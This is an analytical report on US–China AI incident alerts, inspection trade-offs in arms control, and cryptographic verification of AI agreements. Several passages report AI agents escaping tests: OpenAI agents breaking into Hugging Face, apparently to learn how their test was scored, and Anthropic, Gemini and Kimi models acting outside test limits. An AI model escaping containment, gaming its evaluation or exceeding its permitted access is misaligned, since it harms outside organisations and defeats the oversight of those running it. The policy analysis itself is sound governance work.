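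Civilian cooperation with China went further. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes how it began. After the political opening of the early 1970s, the two countries worked together on nuclear science, power, safety and security. The United States was far ahead, and China was eager to learn. In 2016 they opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Ten years later, NTI (2026), a nuclear security nonprofit, reported that strategic competition had derailed official cooperation in the field, though experts from both countries still met at the centre that July. Accidents and theft were no less dangerous than before, so a shared interest in preventing them was evidently not enough to keep the governments working together.

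The comparison with AI fails partly because RLHF changes the model itself, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more destructive. Locks did have some military value, since the United States fitted them to weapons it kept in Europe, where allied forces might otherwise have been able to use them. But the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities without better locks. A safety method that let China's AI agents work unsupervised, by contrast, might well change which country was ahead.

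American engineers also knew that their locks worked. No developer has a method that reliably stops a capable model from deceiving people, as OpenAI showed when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Much of what the United States could share with China is therefore unfinished research, and sharing it would require long contact between scientists who also know how to make models more capable. Many of these scientists work for private companies, which would be helping a competitor as well as a foreign state.

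Standards for protecting model weights may be AI's closest equivalent to the early locks. They make theft harder without making a model more capable, and Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop them together while keeping their actual defences secret. But a state that helped its rival guard its weights would also make that rival harder to spy on and sabotage.

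## Warning a rival of an AI incident: the US–China channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. A government that used it would show candour, but would also admit a failure and might reveal that one of its companies had an unreleased model with a dangerous ability. If the government kept quiet and its rival found out anyway, the rival could conclude that the government was careless about safety and was also hiding its progress.

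### The route of an alert

If an American company's AI agents escape from a test and get into a Chinese electricity supplier's computers, the company has to notice before it can warn anyone. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models compromised three outside organisations in July 2026 and that the company found out only later. An alert that gives the times of the escape and the discovery shows that somebody is monitoring the agents, but it also shows how long an intruder can go unnoticed.

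Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Other people then run copies on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them, so incidents are harder to detect. Beijing might therefore send fewer alerts than Washington even if Chinese models misbehaved just as often, and Washington might mistake that for concealment.

The company must then tell its own government. Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the plan lacks private-sector involvement. A company that expects its report to reach Beijing has a reason to tell Washington less, or to wait until its lawyers have reviewed the wording. Officials could promise to remove the company's name before passing the report on, but there are so few frontier developers that a rival could often guess it.

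The government next decides whether to warn its rival. Suppose that admitting the incident would do the government 3 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that hiding it and getting caught would do 10. Silence then does the government less expected harm if the chance of getting caught is below 30%. (The numbers are invented and leave out the harm a warning could prevent.) A Chinese electricity supplier would probably discover an intrusion into its own network, but China would be much less likely to learn of a model that got past its safeguards inside an American laboratory and harmed nobody outside. If each government can choose what to report, the channel will mostly carry news that would have come out anyway. Getting that news early could still help engineers limit the damage.

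The alert can be short. Engineers in China would need to know which systems the agents reached, what they did there and how to recognise them, but not the model's name, its test scores or how it escaped. Even so, describing the intrusion would reveal at least some of what the model can do, and China could use any flaw the agents exploited to attack systems whose owners hadn't yet fixed it.

Officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the alert. Suppose they initially think there is a 40% chance that the intrusion is a deliberate American attack. They expect Washington to report 60% of real accidents and to send a cover story for 5% of attacks. An alert then lowers their estimate to about 5%, while silence raises it to 61%. Before the channel existed, they would have learned very little from silence, so a channel that nobody uses can leave a rival more suspicious than no channel.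 The benefit of an alert also depends on how much they trust Washington. If they expected a cover story for half of all attacks, an alert would lower their estimate only to 36%.

China's reply would also reveal information. If Chinese engineers asked about one type of industrial controller, Washington would learn that China depends on it. Washington would also watch how Beijing used the alert, and probably wouldn't send another if Beijing used the first as grounds for sanctions.

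### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face and into OpenAI's own systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face is an American company, but Chinese developers distribute models through it, so Beijing had a practical reason to want to know what the agents had reached. The US–China channel didn't exist yet. The table shows what a useful warning could have contained.

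| Content of the warning | Use to China | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents in a company's test broke into an outside platform, and no government ordered it | Less reason to suspect a state attack | The company failed to contain its own agents |
| When the break-in began, and whether it is over | Shows how urgent precautions are | How long the company took to notice |
| Which files and accounts the agents reached | Chinese developers can check their models on the platform | Part of what an unreleased model can do |
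| Traces that the agents leave behind | Defenders can search their own networks | Some of the agents' methods |
| When the next update will come | Less need to guess in the meantime | Very little |

The warning could have left out the model's name, the design of the test and the details of any flaw that other organisations hadn't yet fixed. Whether to include the number of agents would have been harder to decide. Hundreds of agents working together would interest any military planner, but the number became public within weeks, and an alert that had mentioned only "some agents" would then have looked evasive.

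A quick alert also couldn't have explained why the agents did it, because investigators were still working that out in August. The honest first message would have been that an American company had lost control of its agents and didn't yet know why. That would probably have worsened Beijing's safety fear for a while. It would have worsened the racing fear less, although officials could have inferred that OpenAI had a model good enough at hacking to break into a real company.

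Silence would have kept little secret, since Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the intrusion. By September, China's minister of state security had publicly named an OpenAI model as a risk to Chinese infrastructure, whether or not this incident prompted him. A warning might not have changed his view, but it could have given Chinese defenders more time to prepare.

Both the United States and China would have had something to admit. The German Marshall Fund lists similar cases from the following weeks in which models, including Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. Two governments may find it easier to report failures when both have them.

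### From Beijing in May to the White House in September

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May, but didn't formalise it. Relations over AI then got worse. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

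Twelve days later, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said it was very important for the world's two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI".

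Bessent was asking for more openness, but Trump was promising little change. On the day of his White House talks with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said China's position was the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) also quotes a Bloomberg report that he expected no moves towards guardrails at the summit.

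After the visit, each government published its own account of the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely except in a few words.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
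| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use the term, but that the Chinese text kept "AI" and Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the new term. The difference is probably harmless while both governments mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble later because most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. Under that definition, the American text would cover no incident that has happened so far, while the Chinese text could cover a self-driving car crash.

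The larger problem is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Beijing's account of the leaders' conversation added that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. Lonergan connects the phrase about human control with a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work could be relevant to AI too, since an AI incident that looked like an attack would quickly become a military matter.

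### Bessent's speech and a new chip rule

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue so far on November 10, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

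Exchanging testing practices, even if only procedures, could make the channel work better, because two governments that test for the same dangers are more likely to agree on what counts as a serious failure.

Bessent said that each country should be able to warn the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). His wording doesn't oblige either country to send a warning. It also refers to each country's own models, so it's unclear whether China could use the channel to ask about an American agent it had found in its networks. Such a question might be more urgent than a warning, since the victim may notice an intrusion before the developer does.

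Six days after the speech, on the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around its chip controls by renting computing power abroad. The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

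Washington presented the chip rule and the safety talks as separate matters, but they are harder to separate from Beijing's point of view. Lim and Kok report that China professes to take AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Within one week, the United States offered to help China avoid accidents and made it harder for China to train its best models. The offer might ease fears about safety, but the rule would confirm the fears of anyone in Beijing who was already worried about a race.

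### What the leaders settled in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Earlier that day, Trump had told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then rejected regulation that would "control and stifle" it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), relying on White House press pool reports, reports that he opposed "robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". In the first version he opposes strict rules from anyone, while in the second he is objecting to international ones. A voluntary alert channel is compatible with both versions, but a binding duty to report incidents might not be.

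After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed on the value of at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These two descriptions don't cover the same cases. A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but few people would call one drone strike a major military action.

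The Chinese account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two sides. It doesn't mention military decisions, the incident channel or an exchange of testing practices. Beijing may well accept Bessent's version, but it hadn't published anything committing it to that. By November 28, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

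The two governments therefore left Shenzhen with a shared principle about human control, at least in general terms, but no public progress on the channel. They haven't announced what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel, how soon a warning would have to arrive, or what the recipient should do with it. Private rules may exist, but American and Chinese companies would need to know at least some of them, since their staff would be the first to see most incidents.

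The missing triggers probably matter most, because without them neither side can tell what the other's silence means. If Washington discovered an incident that Beijing hadn't reported, Beijing could reply that it didn't qualify, and Washington couldn't tell whether that reply was sincere. The two governments may sincerely disagree about what qualifies. Lonergan points out that China considers AI's risks to the rule of the Communist Party as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore treat a chatbot that spread banned political material across China as a national security incident, while Washington might consider it an ordinary product failure.

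Bessent also argued in the CNBC interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". A Chinese official who believed that would still have heard the US Treasury Secretary describe China's models as a threat and American dominance as the defence against them.

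### How much to expect of the channel

Lonergan thinks people should judge the dialogue and the channel by the modest standard of confidence-building measures. Both would fail as arms control, because they leave the balance of AI power unchanged and nobody can verify or enforce them. By her standard, the channel would succeed if it reduced the risk of an accident starting a conflict.

She thinks both governments have a reason to want that, even though they are competing hard. Both are putting AI into military systems and decision-making, and both worry about how it might affect decisions on nuclear weapons. A 2021 Chinese position paper listed strategic miscalculation and conflict escalation among the risks of military AI.

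Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing makes a similar case. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries would only need to recognise shared vulnerabilities to set up the channel, without having to trust each other first. Named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. His argument is plausible for an accident that both sides want to contain. But some trust is necessary, as the cover-story example shows, because an alert is of little use to a government that expects the sender to lie.

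The sceptics mostly doubt that anyone would use the channel in a crisis. In 1999, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. One side had made a deadly error and needed to explain it before the other treated it as an attack, which is close to the situation the AI channel is for. The case suggests that a better telephone line might not help if officials in Beijing don't want to answer until their leaders have decided on a position.

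Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks a channel would be easy to set up but questions whether the two countries would use it effectively. He expects the competition to change little, with companies on both sides still seeking an advantage. The German Marshall Fund had low expectations because earlier talks between the two countries had produced little except frustration. The suspicion that safety talks also serve as a source of intelligence gives each side a reason to answer follow-up questions as briefly as it can.

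None of these objections shows that the channel would do harm, but neglecting it could, since a rival that expects alerts will read more into their absence. This favors a narrow definition of an incident that both sides will follow. They could begin with incidents in which one country's AI gets into the other's computer systems, because the victim would probably find out anyway and the sender would gain little from silence.

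Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, proposed an even smaller first step at a discussion there in October. Under his "selective sharing", the two sides would exchange limited information about incidents, including ones that are already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he thought the November talks could feasibly produce some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. The Hugging Face break-in would make a good first exercise because almost none of the information would still be secret. Officials could work out who would have called whom, how quickly and with what information. The exercise wouldn't show them whether the other side would report an incident that nobody else knew about.

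## Why inspections that show restraint can also serve espionage

A government that doubts its rival's reports can ask to send inspectors. Inspectors who come to confirm that a data centre keeps to agreed limits will also see its security measures, equipment and staff. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to agreements on weapons. A deal has to be transparent enough to expose cheating, but secure enough that inspection doesn't weaken the inspected side.

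### A deal without inspectors

In the model, one state (the builder) might arm in secret, and another (the watcher) wants to prevent this. Under a deal, the builder refrains and the watcher rewards it with a better share of whatever they are disputing. If the watcher has only its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

- δ is the discount factor, the value now of a payoff of 1 in the next period.
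- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the watcher detects a period of secret arming.
- *S* is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the most the watcher can offer as a reward.
- *G* is how much better off the builder would be with the new weapons than if the watcher caught and punished it.
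- *k* is the builder's cost of arming for one period.

The left side is the reward a builder expects to lose by cheating. The builder loses the reward if the watcher detects the cheating, and also if the cheating succeeds, because everyone can then see the new weapons. The right side is what the builder expects to gain from cheating, minus the cost.

With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.05, *S* = 1 and *G* = 3, the right side is 0.22 and the left side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so the watcher needs a detection chance of about 16% per period. Even at that rate, the watcher would catch a builder that kept trying before it succeeded about 59% of the time, because the builder would need ten periods on average to succeed.

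Faster or more valuable cheating requires better detection. If λ doubles to 0.2, the watcher needs a detection chance of 43%, and if *G* doubles to 6, it needs 49%. Automated AI research could increase both λ and *G*. A shared fear of accidents lowers the detection chance needed, because it makes avoiding a race worth more to both states. If that fear raises *S* to 1.5 and leaves *G* at 3, a detection chance of 7% is enough. So if two rivals convinced each other that their AI was safe, they might need closer monitoring to keep them from racing.

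### What leaked secrets do to a deal with inspectors

Inspectors raise τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the builder was arming, thorough enough inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Leaks change that result. A deal with inspectors still has to meet the condition above, but now the watcher may be able to use what its inspectors learned in a conflict. The deal also has to meet a second condition:

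1 + δ*W* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*W* is the value of a conflict to the watcher once its inspectors have been inside. *N* is the builder's value once it is newly armed, and *V* is its value if it shuts the inspectors out, tries to arm and fails. The right side is the total value of the dispute at 1 per period forever, or 10 when δ is 0.9. The left side adds the current period's 1 to what each state could get by breaking the deal openly. If the left side exceeds that total, no way of dividing it gives both states enough to keep the deal.

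The earlier figures fit a case where *N* is 3.5, *V* is 0.5 and, if nothing leaks, *W* is 8.5. The left side is then 9.32, so the deal is possible. But the deal fails if leaked secrets raise *W* above about 9.26, only 9% higher, because the watcher then gains too much from using them.

Smaller leaks also do damage, because the more the inspectors have already learned, the more closely they need to look. If leaks raise *W* to 9 and leave the builder's own prospects in a conflict unchanged, the two states would together lose 0.5 in a conflict instead of 1. The watcher can then offer only half the reward, and the detection chance it needs rises from 16% to 43%. At a *W* of 9.2, it needs 79%.

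### Iraq protected its leader and seemed to be hiding weapons

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons in 2003, when the United States invaded largely to get rid of them. Both countries would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq proved that it had disarmed and the United States left it alone.

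American spies and satellites couldn't prove that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and the programme came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to be able to go almost anywhere.

But the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. An inspector couldn't rule out weapons at these sites without learning how to reach Saddam, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved them. In captured recordings, Saddam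 and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might also be protecting itself, but in 2002 the agencies still concluded that the weapons programmes continued. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq was so good at concealment that a lack of direct evidence seemed normal. Governments could make the same mistake about AI if they assume that a model held back for testing is being hidden.

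American suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before and planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Saddam had also come to think that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, which gave him another reason to resist. An older explanation is that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for this and plenty against it.

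An AI treaty could easily repeat the error. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could presume a state guilty if it refuses to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation does. Under such a rule, Iraq would have been presumed guilty for guarding a palace. But without the rule, a cheating state could keep inspectors out of a secret laboratory by calling it a security site.

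### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Warships could be monitored without inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of one "from one source or another". Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, because conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production.

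A state may refuse inspectors because it is weaker than others believe. Inspections of this kind had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them for itself. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the head of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard". France might then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it from Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

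In 1951, a CIA report recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though the agency saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites had become good enough to count missile silos.

Satellites couldn't follow the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere inspections" of these missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections by the Soviets. The two sides agreed after the Americans narrowed the request to a single production plant, with a sensor to check the missiles that left it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that a banned Soviet missile and a permitted one looked identical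 from outside, but a detector could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

The Soviet leaders changed their minds for another reason, which was that they concluded their generals had opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would embarrass the military without weakening it. This supports the theory's claim that a feared loss of security can block a deal, but it also shows that officials may exaggerate the loss for reasons of their own. Companies can do the same. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets.

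In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history. Nearly every state agreed to reveal where its nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The strongest inspection systems have no known major failures, although weaker ones missed secret sites. Baker thinks that with enough preparation, secrecy about AI would be no harder to manage. But knowing where a missile base is doesn't help a rival build missiles, whereas an inspector who reads a laboratory's training code may learn how to build a better model. Baker's conclusion therefore depends on ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data and software on them.

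### What an AI inspector would need to see

Checks on racing seem easier to accept than checks on safety. Inspectors can judge whether a state is racing from its chips, its power use and the size of its training runs, all of which leave physical traces. To judge whether a model is safe, they may need the model itself, its test results and logs of its behaviour, which are much closer to developers' secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that facts about how a developer trained a model rarely settle whether it is safe, so someone has to test the finished model.

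The table compares five promises that a state might make.

| Promise | What a checker would need | What else the checker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Train no model above an agreed size | Chip counts, power use, network traffic and some record of each job | How fast the state can gather computing power, and which sites do military work |
| Run no hidden data centres | Satellites, spies and short-notice visits to suspicious sites | Secrets of sites that turn out to have nothing to do with AI |
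| Stop research into better training methods | Code, experiment logs, interviews and resident auditors | The methods themselves |
| Release no model until it passes safety tests | The model and its test results | What the model can do, and where its safeguards fail |
| Monitor models in use | Logs of what users ask and what models do | Customers' data, and tricks that get past safeguards |

Information about chips and power can reveal more than whether a state is showing restraint. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers what a monitor might request to confirm that a training run stayed below a limit: how many chips the state has, how they connect, how busy they are, what passes between them and what the run is doing. The answers could reveal weak points in the state's computing supply and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Baker and colleagues point out that finding a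 data centre is much easier than working out what it is being used for.

The third promise in the table, to stop research, is about racing, and checking it could be more intrusive than any safety test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that limits on chips alone wouldn't stop progress, since better methods and data also improve models. It cites an estimate that researchers used less computing power than eight H100s, a standard AI chip, to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) claims, based on a single analysis, that outsiders could detect a hidden site with the power of about 10,000 H100s. Cheating on that scale would be far easier to detect than small experiments, and Scher notes that many ideas need large experiments to show whether they work. Even so, inspectors checking a ban on research would have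 plenty to look for inside laboratories.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, including full-time auditors inside companies, software that monitors employees' devices, AI review of all code, and automatic screening of every request people make to models. Scher warns that some of these methods could leak security secrets if governments set them up carelessly.

When the danger is automated research, checking for racing requires much the same access as checking for safety. To assess Anthropic in 2026, METR used a private version of the company's risk report and extensive other unpublished data. A rival worried about a race would also want to see this material.

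Some safety checks also reveal less than the table indicates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states with few chips containing trusted monitoring hardware use them only to verify tests of the finished model, not the whole training run. This would keep most of the training methods secret but still reveal a test score.

How much access inspectors need therefore depends more on what is promised than on whether the promise addresses fears about a race or about safety. They can check limits on chips and data centres mostly without access to a company's software, but they need deeper access to check limits on ideas or on how a model behaves. Most safety promises concern behaviour, so the original distinction between race and safety promises is a fair first guess. It becomes less reliable as AI progress comes to depend more on better methods.

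A rival that learned the layout and security of a data centre through an AI inspection could also use them to plan sabotage, much as a tour of Saddam's palaces would have helped people planning a coup. If it learned training methods, it could use them to catch up. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading American and Chinese laboratories already understand technical measures such as the computing power used in training, so publishing them wouldn't change the balance between the two countries. That may be right about industry-wide measures, but it wouldn't apply to details of an unreleased model or the weak points of a particular building.

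Better tools could eventually let inspectors do their job while seeing less, but few of these tools are ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that, until they are, governments can often make up for missing technology with more access, such as physical inspections of data centres. The first AI agreements might therefore need the most intrusive inspections, when the two sides trust each other least.

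Treaty language offers limited protection against espionage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let inspectors demand visits to suspicious sites and require them to take "every precaution" to protect secrets. It models these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections, which members can't refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever requested one.

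### How fear of spying leads to demands for more access

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Washington wanted inspections because instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, while Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

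Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, uses this episode to introduce an argument about AI. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs and let a joint body monitor them. Each side fears spying, so it limits what the monitors can see. These limits leave doubt about compliance, and politicians and officials who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying again.

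AI could speed up this kind of espionage. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from permitted data. Routine compliance reports, for instance, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combine them with satellite images and hiring records. The other side can also store the data and analyse it again with future systems. A state deciding what to disclose has to allow for software that doesn't exist yet, so better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach.

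Doubts about verification can be real and still serve a political purpose. Opponents of the test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Supporters thought the remaining risk was acceptable, while opponents saw it as reason enough to reject the treaty. Daley expects similar disputes over what size of secret training run monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

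The argument is plausible and has historical examples, but nobody has measured how strong the effect would be for AI. The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a contrary case, since the United States asked for less access and got a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions. It is harder to say whether they would accept the checks.

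Daley thinks joint technical tests could slow the cycle if they start before governments fix their positions. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but that pace is far too slow for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also discusses how to conduct research on verification that both countries would trust. Daley's other main proposal is filterability, his term for monitoring that shows whether a side is complying without revealing its other secrets, and that lets the inspected side check that those secrets are protected.

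Delay also matters because a deal can need more monitoring over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which both countries' computing power keeps increasing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up, so its rival has less time to respond and needs closer monitoring. In Gan's illustrative example, both countries have reason to keep the pause until about month 19, but if monitoring costs twice as much, they can't sustain it even at the start. These costs cover only resources, not the damage from leaked secrets, which would make the pause even harder to sustain.

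Daley's argument applies only when both rivals want an agreement. He thinks an exchange of warnings is most attractive when both expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. A leader that expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to join, because warnings would help its rival respond in time. It would probably refuse even inspectors who could learn only whether it was complying, unless the rival offered something else in return or the leader feared an accident enough to accept monitoring.

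## Proving a claim without revealing the secrets behind it

Inspection would be far less dangerous if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying. The neutron detector used under the 1987 missile treaty came close to this, because American inspectors could use it to check whether a missile was of the banned type without anyone opening the warhead. AI has no equivalent yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but nobody has a comparable way to detect beforehand that a model will do harm.

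A state can instead run an agreed program on its secret data and show its rival only the result. Ideally, the rival learns that a statement is true, such as "no training run exceeded this size" or "this model passed the agreed test", and almost nothing else. The tools for this come from cryptography and from security features that chipmakers built for commercial customers. They ease the trade-off between transparency and security, but how much depends on what the state wants to prove and how often it must do so.

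### A private test, step by step

Suppose China wants to know whether a new American model stays below an agreed level of hacking ability. The two sides first settle on the test program, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts at each task, and the pass mark. Experts from both countries then read the program line by line. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this a great improvement on human inspectors, who remember whatever they see. Both sides can check that a program keeps and sends only what the test requires.

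The test tasks can stay secret so that the developer can't train its model on them. Harack points out that a test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

Next, the developer commits to one particular model by putting the file containing its weights through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. The developer then hands over the string, called a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model it will test without revealing it. China can commit to its tasks in the same way, so that it can't swap in harder ones later.

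Both sides then load their secrets into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The enclave also issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. It recalculates both strings and stops if either has changed. Otherwise, it runs the test and outputs a single word, "pass" or "fail". Both sides can read the outgoing message to check that it contains nothing else.

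After release, someone has to confirm that the model the public uses matches the string. Otherwise the developer could test a weak model and release a strong one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in secure hardware during ordinary use as well, so that a verifier can compare the released model with the tested one.

A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information, and the weights of a large model take up trillions of bits, so a tester couldn't steal a model this way. But a dishonest tester might still learn something valuable, for example by writing secret tasks that a model passes only if its developer used a particular training method. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 report that Harack led at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends work on "meta-evaluations", which show that a secret test does what its owner claims, but says they may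 never be perfect.

### Trials so far

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the basic exchange. According to Harack, they inspected the code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any party revealing its data to the others. He thinks the approach could work at scale today.

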